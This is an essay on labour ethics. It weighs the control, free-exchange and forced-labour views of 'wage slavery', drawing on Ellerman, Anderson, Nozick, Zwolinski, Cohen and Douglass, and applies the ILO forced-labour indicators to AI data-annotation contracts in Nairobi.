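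George McNeill, a leading member of the Knights of Labor, gave the general reason. A buyer can normally use what he buys as he likes. But a worker, unlike a seller of coal or cloth, has to come with what he sells, and so "he who sells his labor sells himself". The employer therefore has power over the worker, even if he is kind and uses it gently.

Terence Powderly, who led the Knights from 1879 to 1893, did not think workers could escape by going back to small farms and workshops. Railways and factories already joined the work of thousands of people, so one person could no longer control his part of it alone. The Knights concluded that people who worked together should govern their work together. In a producer cooperative, they could do this by owning the business and choosing its directors and overseers. The Knights considered two other arrangements weaker. A consumer cooperative, like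 the shop at Rochdale in England, gave its members cheaper goods but left them working for someone else. Profit-sharing raised workers' incomes without necessarily letting them decide anything.

The Knights accepted managers and technical experts so long as the workers could hold them to account. They sometimes won part of this control without owning the business. In Wanskuck, Rhode Island, their local assembly for a time set the pace of work and judged the finished product. During a strike of carpet weavers, the manufacturers' journal warned that a victory for the strikers would leave employers only "nominal owners of the mills".

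### Lincoln's reply

Abraham Lincoln gave the best-known American answer to the charge of wage slavery in a speech to farmers in Milwaukee in September 1859. He was arguing with defenders of slavery such as the South Carolina senator James Henry Hammond, who had told Northerners that their hired labourers were effectively slaves. Lincoln replied that few Americans remained hired labourers for life. In his account, a penniless beginner worked for wages, saved enough to buy land or tools, worked for himself, and eventually hired another beginner. If someone remained a hired labourer all his life, Lincoln blamed a dependent nature, folly, improvidence or exceptional bad luck rather than the system.

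Lincoln defended wage work as a stage on the way to independence, which implies that a lifetime of it needs some justification. The Knights attacked the promise that workers could move on. Henry Sharpe, their main writer on cooperation, granted that the wage system offered "many prizes", but most workers would never win one.

Simple arithmetic supports Sharpe. If every business had one working owner and ten hired hands, and everyone took an equal turn as owner, each person would own a business for less than four years of a forty-year career. Lincoln's ladder works for nearly everyone only where most businesses are tiny, as many Midwestern farms were in 1859. In the United States today, only about one worker in ten is self-employed, and some of them, including many contractors on data-work platforms, are self-employed only in the sense that no company has hired them. Lincoln meant people who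 owned their means of earning a living and sold what they made.

### Ellerman's argument from responsibility

So far the control view rests largely on a comparison with slavery, which a critic can dismiss as exaggeration. The American philosopher and economist David Ellerman, in *Inalienable Rights*, tries to turn it into a proof. He starts from history. People now tend to think that slavery and absolute monarchy were wrong because they were forced on their victims, but the ablest defenders of both appealed to consent. A man might sell himself to pay a debt, they said, and a people might agree to obey a king. To defeat these arguments, opponents had to show that some contracts are invalid even when both sides enter them willingly. Ellerman thinks that what they showed condemns employment as well. His argument has four steps:

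1. A person is responsible for what he deliberately does, and he cannot hand that responsibility to anyone else, even if he agrees to.
2. The parties to an employment contract act as if the employee had handed it over.
3. A contract to hand over what nobody can hand over is invalid, which is why courts do not enforce contracts of voluntary slavery.
4. The employment contract is therefore invalid too.

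The evidence for the first step comes from criminal law. Burczak (2021), discussing Ellerman, imagines an employee named Rick who makes threats during a robbery on his employer's orders. Rick cannot escape conviction by saying that he had sold his labour and the threats were really his employer's. A hired van may be just as useful in the robbery, but it would not be prosecuted. Ellerman (2015) argues in *Abolish Human Rentals* that only human actions can be responsible, however much a tool's services contribute to the result.

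Suppose that Rick and his employer bake bread instead. The law treats them as partners in the robbery, but in the bakery it assigns the whole result to the employer, who owns the loaves and owes the miller for the flour. Rick has the same legal role as the rented oven. Ellerman objects that Rick is a responsible agent in both cases. He thinks that if the law followed the facts, the bakery's workers would jointly own the bread and owe for the flour. They would be the firm, and they could rent the oven and borrow the money. He therefore wants worker-owned firms, and would want them even if every baker were rich.

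The third step relies on the same idea. A man who sells himself into slavery still thinks, chooses and acts. He can obey, but he cannot become a thing, so the contract describes something that never happens. American courts recognized this whenever they tried a slave for a crime, because they tried him as a person.

The influential libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a free system would let an individual sell himself into slavery. Ellerman argues that anyone who thinks consent is enough to justify employment must either agree with Nozick or find a reason to forbid slavery contracts and explain why it does not also forbid jobs. In *Inalienable Rights* he applies the same test to a people's agreement to submit to an autocrat.

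The test is easier to pass than Ellerman suggests. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that a person who sells himself gives up all his future liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting people make their own choices. That reason applies to a contract for life but not to a job one can quit. Randy Barnett, a libertarian legal scholar whose work Ellerman examines, agrees with Ellerman that people cannot really transfer control of themselves. According to Burczak, Barnett infers only that the state should not force anyone to perform labour he has promised. An employee who quits may lose his wages, but nobody may force him to return.

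The second step is the weakest. A baker may sell his claim to tomorrow's loaves for a guaranteed wage today, leaving the employer with the risk that nobody buys them. People often make advance sales like this, and they can do so without treating the baker as a tool like an oven. Courts also treat employees as responsible people. In common-law countries, if a delivery driver knocks someone down at work, the victim can usually sue both the driver and the employer. The argument does show that employees, unlike ovens, are partners in production, but it does not show that partners may not settle for a fixed fee.

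Carole Pateman reached a similar conclusion in *The Sexual Contract* (1988) without relying on ownership of the product. She argued that labour power cannot be separated from the person, so a worker cannot sell it as property and keep himself. An employer who wants to use a translator's skill also needs her attention, judgement and will. He therefore has to be able to direct her, and for Pateman that right of command is what he buys. Her argument still applies to an advance sale of loaves, because the baker has also agreed to be directed until the loaves are done.

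Pateman's version also covers cases that Ellerman's misses. Ellerman objects to renting people, but not to buying a product from its maker. On paper, a platform contractor who sells finished labels at a price per task has not rented himself out. But he still works under direction if the platform uses software to instruct him how to label, time him and suspend him.

### Domination and the firm as a government

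In the 1990s philosophers revived the republican idea of freedom that the Knights had used, and it gives the control view a more exact vocabulary. These modern republicans call a person unfree when he is subject to domination. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit's standard definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices that the other is in a position to make. The power counts as domination even if it is never used. Like the Knights' definition of slavery, this one therefore covers the slave of a kind master, who lives as he likes only while the master allows it and will probably arrange his life to keep the master in a good mood.

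An employee may laugh at a manager's jokes because the manager draws up the rota, even though no one has ordered it. The manager still has this power when they are generous. But impunity is part of the definition, and an employer who must give reasons for a dismissal, and may have to defend them before a tribunal, no longer acts with impunity. On this account control comes in degrees, and laws or unions can reduce the wrong without abolishing employment.

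Elizabeth Anderson's *Private Government* (2017) describes how much of this power American employers have. Anderson, an American philosopher, asks readers to picture a government that assigns almost everyone a superior. The superior can change orders at any time, without notice or appeal, and subjects don't elect their rulers or have a right to hear their reasons. The government can search their belongings and regulate their speech, and the harshest punishment it normally uses is exile. Most people would call this a dictatorship, and Anderson argues that many American workers live under one during the day, with dismissal instead of exile. One of her examples is Apple's retail staff, some of whom lost up to half an hour a day, unpaid, waiting for managers to search their bags.

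She calls such a government private because its rulers can treat their decisions as none of the subjects' business. The term doesn't depend on who owns the firm, so a state factory could be a private government too, as Kropotkin would have expected. She argues that employees usually depend on their managers' restraint, not that most managers are tyrants.

Anderson is less radical than Ellerman. She accepts that firms need some hierarchy but wants limits on it, including legal rights at work and a voice for employees in how the firm is run. In *Historical and Modern Arguments Against Contractual Slavery*, Ellerman describes her criticism as pragmatic and aimed at abuses, and his own as a matter of principle, aimed at the employment relationship itself. Anderson might have few objections to a firm with fair procedures and an elected works council, but Ellerman would still object that its workers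 do not own what they make.

### Can workers simply leave?

Employees, unlike slaves or the subjects of most dictators, can resign. One objection to the control view is that someone who finds a job tolerable enough to stay has accepted its rules, and that calling them unfree insults their judgement.

Bakunin answered that a worker might be unable to leave because he had been paid in advance or had a sick child, and that even if he left, he would only sell himself to another employer much like the first. Anderson writes that calling workers free because they can leave is like saying that Mussolini was no dictator because Italians could emigrate.

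Her comparison is unfair in one respect, since changing jobs is usually much easier than changing countries. Ease of leaving also matters on the republican definition. An employer whose staff can walk into equally good jobs next week will hesitate to take away their stools. Pettit and other modern republicans therefore see promise in a basic income, a regular payment to everyone that would let people refuse a bad boss. This version of the control view is close to the dependence view, because a better outside option reduces both wrongs.

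Gourevitch (2013), in *Labor Republicanism and the Transformation of Work*, thinks this gives up too much. A basic income lets people leave a workplace without giving them a say in how any workplace is run, and he reads the Knights as wanting work itself to change. He also argues that the distribution of property can cause domination without any particular employer being responsible. Where a few people own nearly all the workplaces, someone who wants to do skilled work with others must take orders, even if he could live on his basic income.

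On Ellerman's argument, being free to quit does not make working under orders any less wrong, because a person cannot hand over his responsibility even for an afternoon. That is hard to believe of a student who agrees to wait tables for one evening and could go home at any time. The republican view, on which the freedom to quit matters, is more plausible. It also means that the strength of the complaint depends on each worker's circumstances, such as how long she would take to find other work she wanted and whether she would have a say there.

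### Is obedience only delegation?

A critic can say that employees don't lose their freedom by taking orders, just as passengers don't lose theirs by obeying a ship's captain or violinists by following a conductor. When many people must act together, it makes sense to let one person decide. On this view, employees hand some decisions to a manager because the work goes better that way, and they are paid for it.

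The economist Herbert Simon formalized this idea in 1951. In his model, a worker agrees in advance to do any task within a certain range, and the employer picks one later, when he knows what the business needs. The worker accepts because he does not much mind which task he gets, and the wage compensates him for any difference. The employer cannot assign tasks outside the range. If Simon's model describes ordinary jobs, a worker who follows orders is keeping an agreement that benefits him.

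The Knights would have agreed that someone may have to give directions, as their elected overseers did, but they asked whom the overseer answers to. Delegates act on behalf of the people who appointed them and can lose the post if they act badly. A company's managers answer to its owners, so employees who obey them have not delegated anything. Ellerman takes this distinction from medieval lawyers, who disputed whether the Roman people had given their power to the emperor for good (*translatio*) or only lent it to him (*concessio*). In *Translatio v Concessio* (2012), he argues that employment is a transfer of the first kind.

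Simon's range is also vaguer than his model implies. Few contracts mention stools, bag searches or jokes about the boss, and in practice the employer often decides where the range ends. The delegation story is fairly accurate when an employee can object and win, but not when his only alternative to obeying is to quit.

The reply leaves the control view with a difficulty. Someone in a cooperative with 10,000 members has one vote and spends the day carrying out decisions that others made. Nozick made this point against democracy in general with a story about a slave whose master grows steadily kinder and finally lets his 10,000 slaves govern themselves by vote, and asked at which stage the man stopped being a slave. A defender of cooperatives can say that the member has the same standing as everyone who rules him, and can argue, stand for office and help to remove a bad manager. That is a real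 gain, but it makes managers accountable to him more than it gives him personal control, though a vote in a workshop of twelve can do both.

### A complaint that should outlast a pay rise

No survey can refute the control view's moral claim, since on this view a contented worker may still be unfree. But if many workers share the view's values, we would expect even highly paid people who could easily leave to object to having no say, and some of them to describe themselves as unfree.

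Expert contractors therefore test this view too. If control matters to them apart from money, a doctor earning $200 an hour should still resent rules that change without consultation, monitoring she cannot question, or secrecy about what her work is for. Giving her a say at the same rate should reduce her complaints more than a raise with no say. Paying an annotator in Nairobi far more should remove some of his grievances, but not these. If well-paid contractors complain only when their rates fall, the dependence view is enough to explain their complaints.

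## The free-exchange view: the work is chosen and leaves workers better off

An annotator whose only other work pays $2 an hour can answer the charge of wage slavery by saying that she applied for the job, can stop when she likes, and earns more than she did before. People who hold the free-exchange view think this answer is nearly decisive. They can admit that she is poor and takes orders, but they deny that the company wrongs her by hiring her on terms she accepts. They add that critics who end the arrangement usually send her back to the $2 job.

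Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument that a worker with only bad options still chooses freely. Philosophers who defend sweatshops have since argued that it makes little sense to blame the one buyer of her labor who improved those options.

### Nozick on narrowed choices

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick considered the objection that a worker does not really choose a job when every alternative is much worse. He answered that whether the choice is voluntary depends on what limited the alternatives. Facts of nature do not make a choice involuntary, so a man who would rather fly unaided but has to walk still walks voluntarily. Other people's actions make a choice involuntary only if those people had no right to act as they did.

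Nozick's example has twenty-six women and twenty-six men who all want to marry and who agree on how desirable everyone is. The most desirable woman, A, marries the most desirable man, A′. B would have preferred A′, but he is taken, so she marries B′, who would have preferred A. Each later couple has fewer people to choose from, until Z and Z′ can only marry each other or stay single. Both would have preferred any of the other twenty-five partners. Nozick thought they still marry voluntarily, because nobody who passed them over had a duty to marry them.

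He then turned to a worker, also called Z, who must work or starve because the choices of everyone from A to Y have left him no other option. Nozick concluded that if all of them acted voluntarily and within their rights, Z takes his job voluntarily too. By this reasoning, quasi-voluntary dependence is fully voluntary. The annotator's alternatives are poor because investors built nothing in her town, shopkeepers hired other people and customers spent their money elsewhere, and none of them owed her a better offer.

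Nozick also answered the control view by rejecting the principle that people have a right to a say in whatever importantly affects their lives. When four men propose to the same woman, her decision affects all of them, but nobody thinks that the five should vote on whom she marries. The comparison is less convincing for a workplace, because an employee spends the day carrying out the employer's decisions, while a rejected suitor is still free to do as he pleases. Nozick could only reply that the employee agreed to do so.

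The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen thought Nozick's test for voluntary choice was wrong. In a 1977 essay he compared two farmers. One fences off a path that a villager has a legal right to use. The other, with good reason, fences off a path that he had let a villager use only out of kindness. Nozick would have to say that only the villager with the right of way is forced to walk round, although both villagers face the same sort of fence. Cohen's example shows that someone can be forced to do something even though nobody has wronged him. Defenders of wage work can accept this without giving up much, since they mainly want to show that the employer is not to blame.

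Defenders of this view have more trouble with Nozick's condition that Z's choice is voluntary only if everyone else acted within their rights. Nozick accepted that many holdings of property go back to injustice, and wrote that past injustices might be great enough to require a more extensive state for a time. In Kenya, the colonial government gave much of the best farmland to white settlers and taxed Africans partly to push them into working for wages. Nozick's argument therefore cannot show that a Nairobi annotator's options are poor only because other people made rightful choices. A company that hires her in 2026 is not necessarily responsible for that history, and most defenders now base their case on how the job benefits her.

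### The defence of sweatshops

Zwolinski (2007), in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation*, argues that a poor worker's choice deserves weight even if poverty has left her few options. He imagines a kidnapper who asks his prisoner which of two meals she would like and brings her the one she picks. A second kidnapper asks the same question but brings the other meal. Neither prisoner is free, but the second kidnapper commits an extra wrong by knowingly overriding her preference. Zwolinski thinks that people who close sweatshops to save the workers make a similar mistake. If a woman chooses a sweatshop over theft, prostitution and hunger, closing it takes away the option she thought best.

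His full argument runs as follows:

1. Most sweatshop workers choose their jobs, though from very few options.
2. Their choice is strong evidence that they consider the job their best option.
3. Taking the job away will therefore probably harm them.
4. It will probably also override a decision that is theirs to make, about how to support themselves and their families.
5. Other things being equal, it is wrong to harm people or to override such decisions, so it is wrong to take the job away.

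Zwolinski argues that a minimum wage or a safety rule, like a ban or boycott, can eliminate jobs if it raises costs so much that the company leaves.

The argument is directed at governments, campaigners and consumers. It does not show that employers behave well, and Zwolinski says some exploit their workers. He cites a pregnant worker whose managers threatened to fire her if she sought medical help. She kept quiet even when she began to bleed, and she miscarried. He thinks low pay is different, because nobody has a right to a job with a foreign company, and a company that pays a little does more for the poor than one that stays away.

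This idea is known as the nonworseness claim. It holds that dealing with someone cannot be worse than leaving her alone if the deal benefits her, she agrees to it, and it harms nobody else. Kates (2022), in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, rejects the claim but illustrates it by comparing Apple, which he describes as making its products in Chinese sweatshops, with an invented rival called Mapple, which uses automated factories in California. Critics condemn Apple and praise Mapple, although Mapple has done nothing for workers in China. Joan Robinson, the economist who introduced the word monopsony, made much the same point in 1962, when she wrote that workers were far worse off if no capitalist wanted to exploit them.

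Zwolinski makes a similar comparison within one country. In 1996, workers at a Nike plant in Serang, Indonesia, earned the legal minimum of 5,200 rupiahs a day, while a typical farm worker earned 2,000. Campaigners attacked Nike over the factory workers, but hardly anyone blamed it for ignoring the farm workers.

### Data work as its defenders see it

Data work is in some ways easier to defend than garment work. People with a computer and a decent connection can label images for companies that would never open an office in their town. They don't have to emigrate or move to the capital, and they can work from home while looking after a child. In Venezuela, where inflation was destroying the value of salaries in the late 2010s, even low pay in dollars was worth having.

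Platform contractors can also choose their hours, and in surveys they often give this as a reason for doing the work. This flexibility is worth less to someone like the Kenyan annotator who woke every few hours at night to look for tasks, but it may be the best thing about the job for a student or a parent with another income.

Some vendors go further and present themselves as a way out of poverty. Sama began in 2008 as a non-profit, and its founder, Leila Janah, believed that poor people needed work more than aid. In 2018 the BBC reported that Sama recruited people who lived on about $2 a day and paid them about $9. Janah told the BBC that paying much more would distort the local labour market and could push up the cost of housing and food. That explanation is weak, since Sama employed at most a few thousand people in a city of more than four million. Janah's explanation also confirms part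 of the dependence view, because she was setting pay by what people could earn locally. But raising an income from $2 to $9 a day can change a family's life, and defenders would argue that Sama's critics had not done as much.

Sama is also a small test of Zwolinski's warning. In 2022 it ended its contracts to label violent and sexual text for OpenAI eight months early. According to *Time*, most of the roughly three dozen workers moved to lower-paid projects without their monthly bonus for explicit material, and others lost their jobs. One employee said the workers had told managers that the project let them provide for their families. They preferred the work to what replaced it, as Zwolinski would have predicted, but this doesn't show whether Sama could have paid them more or given them better counselling.

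Expert contractors are the best case for the free-exchange view. A doctor who grades chatbot answers in the evening has a medical practice to rely on, understands what she is agreeing to, and can quit at any time. Whether or not the choice is voluntary for Z, the worker in Robert Nozick's example who must take a job or starve, she has far more options than Z does.

Wages also protect workers from risk, as they did for the baker who sold his claim to tomorrow's loaves. Nozick pointed out that if workers received whatever their products turned out to be worth, people who worked hard making hula hoops after the craze ended would have earned almost nothing. An annotator on an hourly wage gets paid even if the model fails. Platform contractors have less of this protection, since they earn nothing when no tasks are available and may not get paid for work that a reviewer rejects.

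### Can a deal that benefits both sides be unfair?

Alan Wertheimer, the American philosopher who named the nonworseness claim, thought that a deal could leave both sides better off and still be unfair. One of his examples is a court case similar to Hugh Beale's story of the ship drifting onto the rocks. The crew of a tug offered a ship in distress a rope for £1,000. The ship's master agreed, then sued, and the court let the tug keep only £200. Even at £1,000 the ship's owner was far better off than with no rope. But Wertheimer compared the deal with getting the rope at a reasonable price, which is what he thought the owner should have got.

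It is hard to say in general what a reasonable price is, and splitting the gain equally can give implausible results. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water that saves her life. If she values her life at a million dollars, she gets 99.9 per cent of the gain, and an equal split would require her to pay about half a million. The same problem arises with wages, so a worker's small share of the gain does not prove that her pay is unfair.

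Wertheimer proposed a different test, in which a price is fair if it matches what people would agree on in a competitive market where neither side takes advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. By this test, a vendor acts unfairly if it pays less than annotators would earn with several vendors competing for them, as a monopsonist might. But if millions of people want the work, competition might not raise their pay by much, so low pay could still be fair by this test.

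Zwolinski replies that the tug case is not like employment. The tug's crew had a duty to rescue the ship at a reasonable price, so they were threatening to do something wrong. A developer that decides not to hire anyone in Nairobi breaks no duty. To condemn a developer that does hire there for its low pay, a critic has to show that people owe more to those they deal with than to strangers, a claim Wertheimer called the interaction principle. Zwolinski doubts that this is true of money, because a developer can send money to a stranger as easily as to its own annotators, and the stranger may be poorer.

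Kates answers with an analogy about a cake. If a man bakes a cake alone and offers his neighbour a slice, she has no right to complain that the slice is thin. If he supplies the oven and the ingredients and she does the baking, the cake belongs to both of them. He was free to bake with someone else, but once he has baked with her, he may not decide alone how much she gets. Kates thinks that Zwolinski treats the second case like the first whenever he describes wages as help.

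He is right about the word. A developer that needs labels to build its product is not doing the annotators a favour. But the cake example leaves open how big her slice should be, and a defender can say that she agreed to the size before they started baking. Kates replies that nobody should have to bargain for what is already hers. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* presents a recent argument on the other side, that workers' consent is probably valid in many standard cases of exploitation, and that if valid consent changes what the other party may do to them, those cases are not wrong.

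In 2017, the philosopher Joe Horton found a more direct problem for the nonworseness claim. Suppose two children are trapped in a collapsing building, and a passer-by could save one or both but would lose his arms either way. He has no duty to go in. If he does go in, however, it would be wrong to save only one child, even though saving one is better than staying outside. So an act can be wrong even if it is better than another act that is permissible.

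A defender can object that saving the other child requires no extra sacrifice from the passer-by, whereas higher pay costs the company money every hour. This objection matters more the closer the company is to leaving. Suppose an hour of work is worth $20 to a company that pays $5.60, so it keeps $14.40. If it could keep $13 by moving to another country, it would pay up to $7 to stay. A campaign that raised pay to $7 would therefore help the workers, but they would lose their jobs if it raised pay to $8. Zwolinski's warning is right only when pay rises above the most the company would pay to stay, and outsiders rarely know that amount.

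According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who write about exploitation doubt the nonworseness claim. They can reject it without supporting bans on exploitative work. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* (Faraci, 2019) defends the common-sense position that an employer may wrong its workers by paying them too little even when outsiders should not prevent the arrangement. This seems the most sensible view of badly paid annotation. Someone can tell a vendor that its rates are unfair without asking developers to stop buying from it.

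### Cohen's locked room

Defenders of wage work often add, as Lincoln did, that workers can escape it by saving up and going into business. In *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), Cohen agreed that individual workers can. His example was immigrants who arrived in Britain with very little and became shopkeepers by working extremely long hours.

He then described ten people in a locked room with one heavy key on the floor. Any of them could pick up the key and open the door, but the door would let only one person out before locking for good. If nobody tries, each of the ten is free to leave, because nobody would stop him, but only as long as the others don't use their own freedom to leave. Cohen called this collective unfreedom. He thought British workers were in much the same position, because there were more ways out of wage work than people trying to use them, but far fewer than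 there were workers.

In *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), Cohen argued that everyone has a legal right not to work for anyone, which is a real difference from slavery, but that most people cannot afford to use that right.

Vendors like to publicise former annotators who became engineers or managers. These stories show that such moves are possible, but to know how many annotators could make them, one would have to compare the number of better jobs with the number of annotators who want them.

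One answer to Cohen is that collective unfreedom is common and usually harmless. Any one customer of a bank can withdraw all her money today, although the bank could not pay everyone at once, and nobody thinks of the customers as prisoners. Cohen accepted that much collective unfreedom is nothing to regret, but it troubled him that workers collectively cannot avoid putting themselves under someone else's control. His locked-room example therefore cannot persuade someone who sees nothing wrong with working under orders, since that person will not mind that only a few people can stop.

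Defenders also reply that the number of ways out of low-paid work can grow. South Korea and Taiwan went from low-wage factory labour to high wages within about a generation, and their workers did not have to wait for one another to leave. Garment factories may have helped with that, but data work seems less likely to do the same, because a vendor can move its tasks to another country without leaving a building behind.

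Landstrom objects to the choice itself, calling the position of potential sweatshop workers an "oppressive double bind". Landstrom argues that such choices help to keep the underlying injustice going, and that those who benefit from it have a duty not to put its victims in that position. Zwolinski could fairly ask what this duty requires in practice. If it means withdrawing the job, the worker is left with the worse of the two options.

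### Which facts would support the view

Zwolinski admits that his argument depends on facts. A worker's choice shows which option she expected to be best, and she may be wrong. Defenders therefore often cite wages. Zwolinski reports research in which sweatshop wages were three to seven times the average national income in the Dominican Republic, Haiti, Honduras and Nicaragua. Average national income counts children and others who earn nothing, so this comparison makes the wages look better than they are. It would be fairer to compare them with what the same workers would have earned without the job.

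In *The impacts of industrial and entrepreneurial work on income and health*, Blattman and Dercon randomly assigned applicants at five Ethiopian firms to receive a factory job offer, $300 and some business training, or neither. Most of those who took the factory jobs quit within months. A year later, the job offer had made no difference to employment or income, and factory work had significantly increased health problems. The money and training raised earnings by 33 per cent. In an earlier version of the paper, *Occupational Choice in Early Industrializing Societies*, they wrote that applicants seemed to understand the risks and took the jobs while they looked for something better.

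These results support part of the free-exchange view. The applicants knew what they were doing, used the factory as a stopgap and left when they wanted to. But the offer did not make them richer, and many preferred to work for themselves once they had a little capital. Data work might benefit workers more, since it involves fewer injuries and, for platform contractors, no commute. Economists have run a similar randomised study of Sama's training programme in Nairobi.

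The free-exchange view would be best supported by evidence that people with good alternatives choose data work and stay in it, and that the work raises workers' total earnings after counting unpaid tests, periods without tasks and the months after a project ends. The choices of people with no other options are weak evidence of the job's quality.

It also matters whether the buyer has narrowed the workers' other options. Zwolinski accepts that his argument fails if sweatshops make it harder for people to form unions elsewhere in the economy. In El Salvador in 2000, none of the 229 export factories had a union with a collective contract, because employers dismissed and blacklisted people who tried to organise. In 2023, former Facebook moderators in Nairobi alleged in court that the contractor that took over the work from Sama had blacklisted them. If this is true, the buyer's side of the market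 helped create the lack of alternatives that makes its offer look generous.

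## The objection to the word: wage work and forced labour are different things

Someone can think that annotators earn too little and that blacklisting them would be wrong, and still object to calling them slaves. An annotator can resign without the police bringing her back, and nobody can sell her or her children. This objection does not depend on the free-exchange view. Some of its most forceful proponents were abolitionists, and at least one later campaigned against the wage system too.

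### Slaveholders and abolitionists

George Fitzhugh, a Virginia lawyer, compared wage labour to slavery in order to defend slavery. In *Cannibals All! or, Slaves Without Masters* (1857), he argued that employers had a more complete hold over free labourers than planters had over slaves, because free labourers had to work or starve, while slaves ate whether they worked or not. He quoted British accounts of children in mines and factories, much as Marx did ten years later, and thought the socialists were largely right about wage labour, but his remedy was to extend slavery. He concluded that about nineteen people in twenty had a natural right to be slaves, and he did not restrict this to black people.

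Fitzhugh compared the worst factories with an imaginary, kindly planter. Real planters whipped people and sold them, and between 1790 and 1860 slaveholders and dealers moved about a million people from the older slave states to the cotton states, often separating families permanently. But his argument was useful to the South, and abolitionists heard versions of it so often that they became suspicious of the comparison even when labour reformers made it.

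Wendell Phillips, a Boston abolitionist, replied to the labour reformers in 1847 that American labourers, as a class, were "neither wronged nor oppressed", and that if they were, they could defend themselves. They could vote to change bad laws, and by saving they could become capitalists. His argument that labourers could defend themselves is much stronger than his claim that they weren't oppressed. He only needed to show that they had rights that slaves lacked, but he also denied that they had any grievance. He changed his mind after the Civil War. In the early 1870s he put his name to a labour platform that declared war on the wages system and said that it enslaved the working man.

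Harriet Jacobs had better grounds for comparing the two conditions. She had hidden from her owner for nearly seven years in a crawl space under her grandmother's roof. In her 1861 memoir she wrote that she would far rather her children were half-starved paupers in Ireland than the most pampered slaves in America. On a visit to England she had stayed among very poor farm labourers, and she was struck that even there a father could shut his cottage door and know that no master would come and take his wife or daughter.

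### What Frederick Douglass saw

As a slave in Baltimore in the 1830s, Frederick Douglass caulked ships for wages. He found his own jobs, negotiated his own pay and earned up to nine dollars a week, but every Saturday he had to hand all of it to Hugh Auld, his legal owner's brother. In 1838 Auld let him keep whatever he earned above three dollars a week, provided he paid for his own board, clothes and tools. That summer Douglass went to a religious meeting outside the city without asking, and Auld cancelled the arrangement.

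Douglass escaped in September and was soon loading oil onto a ship in New Bedford, Massachusetts. "I was now my own master," he wrote. The job was dirty and hard. White caulkers refused to work beside him, so he took unskilled work at about half a caulker's pay. On either view of wage slavery, he was not obviously better placed than in Baltimore, since he needed the money badly and followed a foreman's instructions. But he kept his wages, and nobody could take away his freedom for leaving town for a night.

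In a speech at Louisville, Kentucky, in September 1883, Frederick Douglass said that working for wages could become a slavery "only a little less galling and crushing" than the kind he had escaped. By then he had watched Southern states rebuild much of the old system by other means. Under Mississippi's 1865 laws, a black worker who quit before his contract ended lost that year's wages, and any citizen could arrest him and return him to his employer. Congress and the army soon ended the first of these laws, but subtler ones followed.

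Douglass paid particular attention to shop credit. A landowner paid his labourers in orders that only one shopkeeper would accept, instead of money. Knowing they could not buy elsewhere, the shopkeeper could sell them his worst goods at his highest prices. When their pay ran out, they bought on credit, and the debt kept them on the same land the following year. Four years later, the sugar workers around Thibodaux struck against a similar system. After touring South Carolina and Georgia in 1888, Douglass called emancipation a fraud because the freedman was free only in name.

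Douglass's earlier and later judgements are consistent. In New Bedford he could leave an employer and take his wages with him, while in the Deep South debt and the law often prevented workers from doing so. He was also careful to say "a little less". His later judgement is good evidence that wage work can come close to slavery when employers can stop people from leaving, but weak evidence about jobs people can quit.

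American courts made the same distinction. In 1907 Lonzo Bailey, a black farmhand in Alabama, took a $15 advance on a year's work at $12 a month and left after about a month. Alabama law treated leaving without repaying the money as evidence that he had meant to cheat his employer, and a court sentenced him to a fine or 136 days' hard labour. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 1911. The justices objected to the state using the threat of prison to keep him at work, not to his wage, his poverty or his signing a contract for a year.

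### The legal test

The International Labour Organization (ILO), now the United Nations agency for labour standards, put a similar test into international law. Its *Forced Labour Convention* (1930) defines forced labour as work that is both "exacted from any person under the menace of any penalty" and not voluntarily undertaken by that person.

*Combating forced labour* (2025), a handbook by the ILO and the International Organisation of Employers, explains what counts as a threat and as voluntary work. A threat counts even if nobody carries it out, and an employer can direct it at a worker's family or colleagues. Work is voluntary if the worker gave free and informed consent to take the job and can leave at any time, so someone who accepts a job because a recruiter lied about it has not given that consent.

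Slavery has a narrower definition. A 1926 treaty defines it as exercising powers of ownership over a person. Trafficking involves recruiting or moving people through force, deception or abuse of their vulnerability in order to exploit them.

None of these definitions covers quasi-voluntary dependence. According to a 2012 ILO booklet for labour inspectors and police, having no other way to earn a living does not by itself put someone in forced labour. Nor do extremely bad conditions, since people sometimes accept them for lack of any other job. The employer has to exploit the worker's lack of alternatives. According to a 2013 legal brief by Better Work, a factory-inspection programme that the ILO helps to run, forced labour also requires coercion by the employer, though a fairly small amount may be enough when the worker is vulnerable.

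In 1982 the Supreme Court of India went further, holding that anyone working for less than the minimum wage was doing forced labour under the Indian constitution, because hunger and poverty could force a person to work as surely as a threat could. This adds a legal minimum to the dependence view. Courts can apply it more easily than Marx's version because they can check whether someone received the minimum wage. But it leaves out workers not covered by minimum-wage law, including many platform contractors.

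### An ordinary annotation contract

Suppose a vendor in Nairobi hires a graduate with no other offer to label street images for a year at $2 an hour. She works legal hours in an office, and software times her work. She signs a confidentiality agreement and can leave on a month's notice.

If she resigns, she loses only her future wages. That is a serious loss, but if it counted as a penalty, nearly every job would be forced labour. She also knew what the job was when she took it. So her contract meets neither part of the test for forced labour, even if she has a good complaint on the dependence view or the control view.

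The ILO's booklet lists eleven indicators that help inspectors recognise forced labour. A single indicator may be enough in some cases, while others require several. The table applies them to her contract.

| Indicator | Her contract | What would look like forced labour |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse of vulnerability | She needs the job, but the vendor adds no pressure | Illegal hours for people who dare not complain |
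| Deception | She knows the tasks and the pay | Violent videos after an advert for call-centre work |
| Restriction of movement | She goes home after her shift | Locked doors or guards |
| Isolation | She keeps her phone and sees her family | No contact with anyone outside |
| Physical and sexual violence | None | Any |
| Intimidation and threats | Her supervisor can dismiss her | A threat to report a migrant to the police |
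| Retention of identity documents | She keeps her papers | A passport in the manager's safe |
| Withholding of wages | The vendor pays her monthly | Back pay that she loses if she leaves |
| Debt bondage | None | A recruitment debt that she has to work off |
| Abusive conditions | Dull office work | Degrading or dangerous work |
| Excessive overtime | Legal hours | Illegal hours under threat |

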